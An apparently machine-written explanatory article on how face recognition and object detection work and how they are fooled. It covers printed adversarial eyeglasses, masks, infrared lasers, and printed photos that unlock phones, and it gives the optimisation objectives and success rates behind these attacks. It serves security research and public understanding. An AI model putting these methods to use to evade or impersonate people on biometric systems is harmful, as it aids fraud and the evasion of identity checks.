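# Adversarial vulnerability of face and object recognition in phones, photo tagging and surveillance

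## How recognition systems decide, and how they are made to fail

Face recognition automatically compares face images, either to check that a person is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Object detection finds and names things in a picture, such as people, cars or guns. Phones use face recognition to unlock, banks and border agencies to check identities, photo services to sort albums, and police forces to look for suspects. Some schools run object detectors on their camera feeds to look for weapons. Nearly all of these systems now use neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that engineers fit to example images until the outputs are right.

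Recognition systems sometimes make mistakes by accident, because the light is poor or two strangers look alike. Sometimes people cause the mistakes deliberately, and the usual accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often that will happen. These errors can harm a phone's owner, a bank that opens an account for a fraudster, or a passer-by whom the police stop in the street. Following one picture through a system helps show how they arise.

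### From picture to template

Most face recognition systems follow the same four steps, described in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026). A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned crop into a list of numbers called a face template (also called an "embedding" or "feature vector"). The last step compares that template with a stored one. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential Google network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

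*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) shows how little of the original picture survives in a face recognition system. A surveillance frame holds about 2 million pixel values. Detection reduces the face to five landmarks, alignment produces a square of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in all), the network turns that into 512 numbers, and the comparison produces a single score. Da Hora argues that institutions treat the 512 numbers as the person and give the person no way to object, and she wants the practice abolished rather than made more accurate. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, the decision depends on a few hundred numbers, so anything that changes them can change the decision.

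Templates of one person lie close together because the network is trained to place them that way. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) introduced a training method that many later systems adopted. The network maps each face to a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the training objective requires an extra angular gap between different people. Training can enforce that gap only on the photographs it uses. For people outside that set, or for pictures designed to break the pattern, templates of one person are still expected to lie close together, and testing supports this to some degree.

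Since the angles carry the information, the usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two templates:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x$ is the template from the new picture and $y$ the stored one. The product $x \cdot y$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity score $S$ is 1 when the two templates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

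For example, with three numbers instead of 512, the phone owner's stored template might be (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. A new photograph of the owner gives (1, 2, 2), also of length 3. The dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing it by the product of the lengths, 9, gives a score of about 0.89. A stranger's photograph gives (−1, 2, 2), again of length 3. The dot product is now −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, and the score is about 0.44.

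### The threshold and the two errors

The system declares a match when the score reaches a threshold that someone has picked. With a threshold of 0.72, the toy phone opens for its owner, who scores 0.89, but not for the stranger, who scores 0.44. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes it open for both.

The surveillance framework described in *City Sentinel* (2026) returns a match when the score passes 0.35. The system described in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people at mass gatherings, uses a threshold of 0.72. Both systems compute ArcFace templates of 512 numbers and compare them by cosine similarity, so a score of 0.5 triggers a match in the first but not in the second. A threshold alone is weak evidence of how strict a system is.

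The strictness of the threshold affects two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. These definitions follow *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. To measure false matches, NIST pairs people of the same sex, similar age and similar ethnicity, because telling a young man from an old woman is too easy to be a useful test.

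Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other. Suppose five pairs of photographs of the same person score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.48, and five pairs showing different people score 0.55, 0.39, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05.

| Threshold | False matches (out of 5) | False non-matches (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because one pair of strangers (0.55) scores higher than one true pair (0.48). Moving the threshold only changes whether the system wrongly accepts the strangers or wrongly rejects the true pair. Only a better network or better photographs could give the true pair the higher score.

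The choice of threshold depends on the purpose. If a phone wrongly rejects its owner, the owner can type in a passcode, but a false match may let a thief unlock the phone. An operator with human reviewers may set the threshold by how many candidates they can check in a day. NIST warns that each developer picks its own scale for similarity scores, so one algorithm scores from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000, and that the right threshold can change with a software update. It also warns that a similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

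A system also normally applies the same threshold to everyone. If the network is worse at telling apart people in some groups, those groups get more false matches, as NIST has found for many algorithms.

### One face against a million

The system has so far compared one face with one claimed identity, which is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. Identification, or one-to-many search, looks for an unnamed face in a gallery, the database of stored templates. A watchlist is a small gallery of wanted people. In the tests in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), verification compares a single score with a threshold, while identification computes a score for every entry in the gallery and ranks the entries by score.

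Every entry is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the person in the picture is not in the gallery at all. One comparison avoids a false match with probability $1 - \text{FMR}$, where FMR is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, all $N$ of them avoid it with probability $(1 - \text{FMR})^N$. The chance that the search produces at least one false match is therefore

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N.$$

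Even with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a million-face gallery for someone who is not in it has a $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%, chance of returning at least one false match.

A search of a small gallery is much less likely to produce a false match. When $N$ times the false match rate is far below 1, the formula reduces to roughly that product. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps 500 known cheats on file. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. If 10,000 people visit each day, the casino still gets about five false alerts a day, which staff have to resolve by checking further photographs, companions or cars.

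The same calculation reveals a weakness in the missing-person system. Its designers chose the threshold of 0.72 on 200 test pairs, where 93% of the declared matches were correct and the system found 81% of the true ones. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* also reports fast searches of galleries of up to 50,000 templates. Since 7% of the declared matches were wrong, the test produced at least one false match among fewer than 200 pairs of different people, a rate higher than 1 in 200. At 1 in 200, a search of 50,000 strangers would yield 250 false matches on average. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate fifty times lower, 1 in 10,000, would yield five false matches per search on average, and more than 99% of searches would yield at least one.

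Real systems depart from the formula in different directions. Lookalikes break its assumption of independence. An identical twin in the gallery can score above a high threshold, and perhaps a sibling can too, so some faces are falsely matched repeatedly while most never are. If the average false match rate stays the same, this clustering lowers the share of searches that return a false match, but people with lookalikes are falsely matched more often.

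Demographic clustering works in a similar way, which NIST illustrates with hypothetical figures. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and never a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then produces a false match about 20% of the time (18% by the exact formula), compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't in it. Women account for nearly all the false matches, though they make up only a fifth of the gallery. A supplier who had calibrated the threshold mostly on men would have promised the buyer a false match rate far below the actual rate for women.

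Developers and operators usually limit false matches in a growing gallery by raising the threshold, which also loses some true matches. Some algorithms rescale each score based on the rest of the gallery. Others index the templates to avoid comparing the new face with every entry. NIST reports that for some algorithms the false positive rate stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. The 63% figure therefore shows why scale is a risk, but it doesn't predict how any particular product will perform. A buyer who wants a prediction has to test the whole search system, not the one-to-one comparison inside it.

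Many police searches have used no similarity threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the closest matches, even if none of them is close. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so such a search always produces false positives even when the system works as designed. The design relies on a human investigator to rule out innocent people by comparing photographs and checking facts unrelated to faces.

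How often false matches occur, and whom they affect, also depends on who passes the camera. At an airport gate, nearly every traveller is on the list for the flight, so false matches are rare and mostly a problem for the airline. A watchlist camera outside a football ground scans tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of whom are on the list, so the people it falsely matches are bystanders.

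### Object detectors

For each picture, an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("person", "handgun") and a confidence score. It has no gallery and stores no templates of individuals. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the system drops any box that scores below it. A lower threshold catches more real weapons but also raises more false alarms over objects such as umbrellas. Like the similarity score, the confidence score is easily misread as the probability that the result is correct. Only a test in the building where the detector is used can establish whether nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are right.

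A detector's output has several parts, so it can be wrong in several ways. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures researchers use: the number of objects that vanish from the output, the number reported where there are none, and a combined precision score that falls when boxes are in the wrong place or carry the wrong label. A person who wants to walk past a camera unseen only needs the detector to miss them, while a false gun alarm at a school happens when the detector reports a gun that isn't there.

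Face recognition also starts with a detector. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses YOLOv8, a general-purpose object detector, to crop faces before computing templates. If the detector misses a face, the system never compares it.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a neural network give a correctly classified photograph a label they chose, with changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

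Their method states the attack as an optimisation problem. In words: find the smallest change to the picture that makes the network output the chosen label, while every pixel stays within its permitted range. In symbols:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The original picture $x$ is a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $r$ is the change, $f$ is the classifier and $l$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. An exact solution is hard to find, so they minimised a weighted sum in its place:

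$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l)$$

The loss measures how far the network's output is from $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily to penalize the size of the change. Training a network reduces a loss by adjusting the weights while the pictures stay fixed, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

Optimised changes made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label every photograph in an assorted set "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The effect depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the images hardly readable, but optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

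Direction explains it better, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a short argument for why. Take a linear score: multiply each pixel by a weight and add everything up. Now let an attacker change every pixel by at most $e$. The worst case is to raise each pixel that has a positive weight by $e$ and lower each pixel that has a negative weight by $e$, so that every single change pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

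$$e \times \sum_i |w_i|.$$

For 10,000 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. In the worst case, an unnoticeable change of $e = 0.01$ per pixel therefore moves the score by 1.0, which may well be enough to carry a picture across a decision boundary. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift from random signs is only about 0.01, a hundred times less. The gap widens with more pixels, because the worst-case shift grows with the number of pixels and the random shift only with its square root.

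Neural networks are not linear, so for them the argument is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues maintain that popular designs behave almost linearly because such designs are easier to train. Szegedy and colleagues had instead pictured small pockets of unlikely images that random sampling around a photograph would almost never hit. To support the linear view, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to design a one-step attack. Under this attack, the error rate of a classifier for distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, but that classifier was linear and so had to fail. Better evidence comes from a non-linear network that misread 89.4% of the altered digits. The changes to those digits were visible, though people could still read the digits easily. Near-linearity is therefore a good working account of why the attack takes so little computation, though these results don't rule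 out other causes.

One defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on the altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the digits were altered with the same method used in training. Kilany and Mahfouz caution that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to attacks that work by other mechanisms, and that the training takes longer.

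In a face recognition system, the attacker tries to change the similarity score instead of a label. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), distinguish dodging, where the attacker wants the system not to recognise her as herself, from impersonation, where she wants it to recognise her as a chosen other person. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), describe both in terms of templates. Dodging lowers the similarity between the altered picture and the attacker's own face, while impersonation raises its similarity to the target's face. The attack succeeds when the score crosses the system's threshold. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder but dodging easier.

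An attacker standing in front of a camera cannot slightly adjust every pixel of the image. She controls only what she wears or carries, and the pattern has to work despite changes in light, distance and pose. But she can make the change within that small area as strong as she likes, so physical adversarial examples are often visible. People see a garish accessory, which gives them no reason to mistake the wearer for someone else.

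### Error, false face and optimised pattern

Adversarial examples are one of three quite different problems that can make recognition systems fail, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Recognition systems make errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. A blurred frame, an old photograph or a lookalike in the gallery is enough to cause one, and the false match and false non-match rates measure these errors. Sharif and colleagues point out that testers have traditionally assumed "zero-effort" attackers, who make no attempt to fool the system. A false match rate of one in a million applies to such people, and a determined impostor may need fewer than a million attempts.

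In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. The recogniser may still be working correctly, because a good photograph of the phone's owner should produce a template close to the owner's. The match score is therefore high, and raising the threshold barely helps. The attack succeeds because the recogniser does not check that a living person is in front of the lens. The defence is a separate check for signs of life (liveness detection), which testers score separately by the share of false faces that a device accepts.

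An optimised pattern exploits the recognition model itself. The face wearing it is real and alive, so a liveness check has no photograph or mask to detect. An algorithm computes the pattern from a network's responses, and the pattern shifts the face's template to a position that no ordinary photograph of that person would produce. Kilany and Mahfouz class eyeglasses as spoof attacks, along with masks and replayed video, because all of them are physical objects. Classifying attacks by mechanism is more useful for working out how to stop them, because a mask works by resembling the victim, while an optimised pattern need not resemble anybody.

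An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the software behind it. The term covers any image delivered this way, including a recording of the victim, a synthetic face, or an image that an optimiser has altered pixel by pixel. Such pixel-level changes are far easier to make by injection than in front of a camera. Injected images also lack the paper edges and screen glare that some checks look for.

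How much an attacker can do with optimisation depends on what she knows about the model. In a white-box attack she has its architecture and weights and can compute directly which change moves the score most. In a black-box attack she can only submit pictures and observe the answers, or guess. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is common outside the laboratory, since developers rarely publish the weights of their products. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, computing the pattern on a model she does have and hoping that it also works on the target.

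Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues already showed adversarial examples transferring between models, but unevenly. The team used two small digit classifiers that made no errors on the training images. Of the adversarial examples computed for the larger classifier, 20.3% also fooled the smaller one, while 6.6% of those computed for the smaller one fooled the larger. Random noise larger than the adversarial changes fooled neither. A transfer rate therefore applies only to the two models tested and the direction of transfer between them.

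## Printed eyeglass frames that change who the camera sees

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames, wore them in front of a camera and got face recognition networks to identify them as other people. Those networks are now a decade old, but later researchers still use the experiment's frames and formula. The debate over how much such laboratory results mean for real cameras also begins with this experiment.

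The team began with edited pictures, where an attacker can set every pixel exactly. Changing the whole face worked in every attempt, for both dodging and impersonation, and the average change was only 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. Nobody could wear a change that small, because printing isn't accurate enough to reproduce it. When the team printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the error averaged 22.9 steps per pixel, about thirteen times the change itself.

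The researchers gave up on subtle changes and made strong ones to a small area. The frames cover about 6.5% of the aligned face image, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. Because people already wear glasses, even loud frames attract less suspicion than heavy face paint, and the wearer can plausibly attribute a misidentification to camera error.

### What the optimiser looks for

To impersonate a target $t$, the attacker looks for the pattern $r$, confined to the frames, that minimises

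$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}\big(f(x+r),\, t\big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r).$$

Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer and $f$ is the network. The loss is low when the network gives the target a high probability. The sum covers many photographs because a pattern computed for one picture may stop working when the wearer smiles or turns her head. The optimiser also shifts and tilts the frames slightly, since real glasses never sit in exactly the same place. For dodging, the wearer's own identity replaces $t$ and the loss changes sign, so the optimiser makes the correct answer less likely.

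The second term, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly. For a single row, it adds up the sizes of the changes from each pixel to the next. A row with the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.3, and a row with 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 2.2.

The third term is a "non-printability score". For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between that pixel's colour and each colour on a list of printable ones. The product is zero if the pixel's colour is on the list. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set how much weight the attacker gives to smoothness and printability relative to fooling the system.

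### Three wearers and six targets

The team attacked three networks. The largest recognises 2,622 celebrities but none of the researchers, so they could test it only with edited pictures. Digitally added frames always stopped it from identifying the person correctly, and 91.67% of impersonation attempts made it identify the person as a randomly chosen target. The team built two smaller networks from it, which recognise 10 and 143 people, including the researchers. With digital frames, both kinds of attack succeeded every time on these networks.

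Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads a little, while the team took 30 to 50 photographs per session. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack worked. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence also passed a threshold.

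| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

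Dodging looks easy here partly because these networks distribute probability over a fixed list of people and name whoever gets the most, rather than comparing templates. A wearer therefore dodges whenever anyone else on the list comes out on top. Even so, wearer C failed completely against the ten-person network with the standard frames, and reached 80% success only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs.

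Impersonation depends heavily on who tries to pass for whom. Four of the six pairs of wearer and target succeeded in at least 87% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. Photographs of the same pair tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to six than to the roughly 200 photographs. That is too small to show whether a system that recognizes more people is harder to fool. The average success rate was higher against the system that recognized 143 people (72%) than against the one that recognized ten (64%), but the targets were different.

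An attacker who wants to get through an office door can imitate whichever employee is easiest, but one who wants to unlock a particular phone must imitate its owner. An attacker-target pair with a low success rate is still useful if the system allows repeated attempts and sets no threshold. At 16% per attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds would be about 58%. With the threshold, the success rates of both weak pairs dropped to zero.

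But operators can't keep raising the threshold without rejecting more genuine photographs. On the 143-person network, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 92.01% of genuine photographs and 0.4% of false ones. Raising it until no false ones were accepted cut genuine acceptances to 41.42%. The two best impersonations passed the 0.90 threshold in every photograph.

The experiment also tested Face++, a commercial cloud service that customers could train on their own photographs. The team trained it on the same ten people and treated it as a black box, submitting pictures and reading the three most likely names and their confidence scores. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. But the glasses were edited into the pictures rather than worn in front of a camera, and the service had only ten people to choose from. The result does show that an attacker can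 use detailed confidence scores to optimise the glasses, and that a monthly cap of tens of thousands of queries won't prevent this.

### Frames that look like ordinary glasses

The 2016 paper did not test its assumption that onlookers would find the frames unremarkable. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018). They trained a neural network, the generator, to design the frames. A second network was trained to distinguish these designs from patterns taken from 8,340 photographs of real eyeglasses, which pushed the generator towards realistic designs. The generator also had to fool a face recogniser. For dodging, its score was the recogniser's combined probability for everyone else minus its probability for the wearer, $p$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the score is $1 - 2p$. It rises from −0.8 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.9 when $p$ is 0.05.

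The researchers then showed flat images of frames to 353 people and asked which ones an algorithm had designed. Participants marked 60% of the real designs as real, 47% of the generated ones and 41% of the ones from the 2016 method. For patterns meant to be printed and worn, the figure was 43%. So the generated frames look less suspicious than the old ones but more suspicious than real glasses. The participants were looking for artificial designs, which a receptionist normally wouldn't be, but they never saw the frames on a face.

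In the same paper, the team checked how often ordinary glasses alone caused dodging. Before the attacks, they digitally added frames with no adversarial pattern to test photographs, and one network for 143 people misnamed 26.87% of the photographs. Adding such pictures to the training data reduced the figure to about 5%, although a smaller type of network still failed 22% of the time. The 2016 study had compared its results with photographs of the wearers without the printed frames, so it is unclear how much of the dodging came from the pattern and how much from having something on the face.

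After the networks were hardened in this way, three wearers tried both methods on four networks. With glasses from the 2016 method, they dodged recognition in 66.57% of video frames and impersonated someone else in 30.66%. With the generated glasses, the rates were 96.50% and 69.70%. Wearer C from 2016, who took part again, never succeeded with the old method against three of the four networks.

The 69.70% average excludes abandoned targets. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another random target and tried again, up to four times. Across the twelve combinations of wearer and network, they tried 22 targets and gave up on ten. Counting those ten as zero would lower the average to about 38%, a better estimate for an attacker who must impersonate one particular person. The published figure suits an attacker who can choose among several targets.

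One frame design can also work for many people. The team trained generators on photographs of 100 people and picked ten designs. For 92% of the remaining people, at least one of the ten prevented recognition by one network, and for 94% at least one worked against another. The test was digital, so the success rate with physical frames is probably lower, but a supplier could in principle sell the same few frames to everybody.

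### Near-infrared cameras

Many access-control systems illuminate the face with near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and photograph it with a camera sensitive to that light. These systems work in the dark, and their images vary less with the surroundings. The images also have one channel instead of three, which leaves an attacker fewer pixel values to change, so there was reason to hope the systems would be harder to fool.

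Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, tested that hope on six models. Their systems resemble deployed ones more closely than the 2016 networks do, because they compare templates. Each person has one ordinary photograph in a gallery, and the system names the person whose template is most similar to the near-infrared image. The attacker knows the model and, to dodge, looks for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

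$$-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g_{\text{own}}\big) + \max_{c \neq \text{own}} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g_c\big),$$

where $g_{\text{own}}$ is the wearer's gallery template and $g_c$ is anyone else's. Suppose the wearer's own photograph scores 0.7 and the closest stranger's 0.3. The sum is −0.4 and the system is right. If the pattern changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.3, and the system names the stranger. The attack works as soon as the sum is above zero.

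Three people wore printed frames in a dark room, and the researchers took ten photographs for each attack. Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photographs and impersonation in 77.77%. Glasses alone do not explain the result, because the same people wore plain frames in their ordinary near-infrared photographs, and without an attack the models correctly identified between 91% and 99.85% of test images.

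Much as in 2016, the impersonations either worked in most photographs or failed in most. Of the 18 combinations of wearer and model, 14 worked in at least seven photographs out of ten, and the other four worked in three or fewer. The average again makes the attack look more successful than it was, because the target only had to rank first in the gallery, with no minimum score.

### Masks, lasers and ultraviolet light

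The pandemic made face masks normal, and a mask has far more room for an adversarial pattern than a pair of frames. Zolfi and colleagues designed such a mask in *Adversarial Mask* (2021) and tested it on 15 men and 15 women, ten times as many wearers as in any of the eyeglass studies. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), recognition accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with a paper version and 4.61% with a fabric one. This is the best evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a few convenient faces, though the study tested only dodging recognition, not passing for someone else.

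Other researchers use light, which, unlike a printed pattern, the attacker can adjust on the spot. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, built a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera. People cannot see the beam, but the sensor records it as a coloured blur that covers part of the face and changes the template. A strong beam hides the face from the detector, while a weaker one can let the system detect the face but misidentify it.

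The team tested the laser with 15 people against one published recognition model and a database of 1,000 users. All 15 matched somebody, which is not very surprising because a match with any of the 1,000 users counted. Matching a chosen person was much harder. For five random targets, the team had all 15 attackers try 190 laser settings each, and the success rate per target ranged from zero to 0.77%. For two of the five targets, no attacker succeeded with any setting.

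The laser attack first simulates the beam's effect, using full knowledge of the model and the database, to find which attacker should try which target and how. In one reported example, this achieves 80% success within about eight seconds. The improvement comes from choosing the attacker as well as the light, so it does little for a lone attacker with one victim in mind. The attacker must also stand 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera and hold the beam steady, which is realistic at an entry gate but hardly so for a camera on a street pole.

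Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, used ultraviolet emitters on a hat instead of printed frames. They assumed a black-box attacker and used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to choose the conditions of the attack. They report substantially higher success than earlier black-box attacks, from several viewing angles. If that holds outside their tests, the attack would avoid two of the usual objections to printed frames, which are that they need a known model and a fairly frontal view.

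### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

There are several reasons to be sceptical of these attacks. Each eyeglass study tested only three wearers in a single room, under steady artificial light or near-infrared lamps. The researchers chose the models and nearly always knew their weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues add that printed patterns can look suspicious and that many attacks reach high success rates only after trying a large number of variants, which an attacker at a real gate cannot do unnoticed. They also ran current detectors on published images of an older attack, in which glasses with infrared lamps had hidden faces from earlier detectors, and the current detectors found the faces.

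*Adversarial Generative Nets* measured how often a dodging pattern computed on one face recognition network also worked on another. It used two published types of network, VGG and OpenFace.

| Computed on | Tried on | Edited pictures | Worn frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63.33% | 17.97% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88.33% | 7.23% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10.00% | 0% |
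| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 11.67% | 0% |

Digital tests overstated transfer by a factor of 3.5 to 12 in the first two rows, and showed some transfer where there was none in the others. Cohen and Sharif found more transfer between closely related models. Among three versions of one architecture, worn frames computed on one version dodged another in 23% to 63% of photographs. Against an unrelated network, frames computed on these versions succeeded in 0% to 13% of photographs, and no worn impersonation transferred to or from that network. An attacker therefore has a fair chance of dodging recognition after guessing the right family of model, but very little chance otherwise.

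Defenders of this research reply that white-box tests deliberately measure the worst case. Cohen and Sharif point out that some systems run on publicly available models and that thieves can steal private ones. They also did not try to make their patterns transfer to other models, and they expect better techniques to raise the rates. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025) compares several ways of varying the pictures, the model or its internal features during optimisation so that the attack works on more than one model. Lighting is also controlled at indoor gates, as it was in the tests.

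Tests in which people wore the frames provide strong evidence that someone who knows the model can avoid being recognised by it, and show that she can sometimes pass for a chosen person. There is little evidence that she could pass for a chosen person on a commercial system whose model she doesn't know, so the sceptic's doubts about that attack are justified until somebody demonstrates it. Researchers have begun to try optimised glasses and 3D-printed meshes on phones that anyone can buy.

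Success rates may also be the wrong thing to look at. Academic papers prize changes that nobody can see, but Cao and colleagues (2024) suspected that people who work with face recognition systems care more about how easily someone can carry out an attack. Their survey, reported in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, supported this. Visible but easy attacks looked more dangerous to commercial systems than invisible but laborious ones.

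The researchers built an easy attack of their own, in which the attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim under coloured light. The photograph is used to impersonate the victim, and the light is meant to fool the anti-spoofing model, which checks that a live person is present. In the laboratory, the attack fooled the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and the whole recognition pipeline 88% of the time.

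Anyone standing nearby would notice a photograph held up under coloured light, so the attack suits unattended cameras. It does not need access to the model's weights, which most of the eyeglass results assume the attacker has.

### What defences achieve

Adversarial training has helped face recognition models the most in these tests, but more against impersonation than dodging. Cohen and Sharif further trained their most accurate model on faces with adversarial rectangles pasted over them, but not on adversarial eyeglasses. Its accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 99.80% to 99.56%. When people wore the adversarial eyeglasses, the success rate for impersonation fell from 96.66% to 36.66%, but the rate for dodging fell only from 100% to 96.66%.

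The reason is probably geometric. To impersonate someone, the pattern has to move the template close to one particular point, which is harder with a more robust model. To dodge recognition, it only has to move the template away from the wearer's own, in whichever direction is easiest. This training would somewhat help a bank or a phone maker, whose main worry is impersonation, but would do almost nothing for an operator searching for wanted people.

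The 36.66% is an average of three very different results. One wearer passed for the target in all ten photographs, another in one and the third in none. The defence therefore stopped two of the three attacks almost completely but did nothing to stop the other, and a system owner would not know in advance which kind of attacker to expect.

Pattern detection leaves the recogniser unchanged and adds a second network to detect signs of tampering. In the 2018 study, such a detector made no errors on 20 people it had not seen in training, but only against attacks made without knowledge of the detector. The team then trained the generator to fool both the detector and the recogniser. Digital dodging still succeeded every time, and the success rate for impersonation stayed between 90% and 100%.

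Evading the detector made the frames less convincing. Study participants took 51% of the digital frames for real when the generator didn't have to evade the detector and 42% when it did. A detector may therefore push attackers towards patterns that a guard, if there is one, is more likely to notice.

The simplest defence is to have people remove accessories before a face check, which requires no model training. Sharif and his co-authors notified the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security checks, and suggested that travellers take off glasses, hats and possibly jewellery. Cohen and Sharif likewise recommend having a person make sure that nobody wears accessories, though they concede that this is relatively expensive. The defence works against any pattern on any accessory, whatever network the camera uses. It is practical at border posts, where staff can ask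 people to remove accessories, but not for cameras on shopping streets.

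## Phone face unlock and the printed photograph

A printed photograph of the owner unlocked most of the phone models that two consumer organisations have tested in recent years. This is the simplest kind of presentation attack, and it works because the phones it unlocks have no effective liveness check. Attackers seldom need anything as elaborate as optimised eyeglasses to get into someone else's phone.

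Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them with a photograph. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from the Dutch Consumers' Association. Both organisations had found lower rates in earlier tests, according to Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* and Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*.

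| Test | Phones tested | Opened by a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch association, earlier test | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Which?, first results, from August 2022 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which?, from October 2022 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Dutch association, from June 2023, phones still on sale in July 2026 | 133 | 92 (69%) |

Which? used ordinary office printouts of photographs that were not especially high-resolution, and the earlier Dutch test included pictures from social media and security cameras.

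The rows of the table can't be added together because they overlap. The OnePlus 15, for example, failed both organisations' tests. The table also counts models rather than phones in use. Apple sells a few models in very large numbers, so the share of people whose phone can be unlocked with a photograph is probably well below two thirds.

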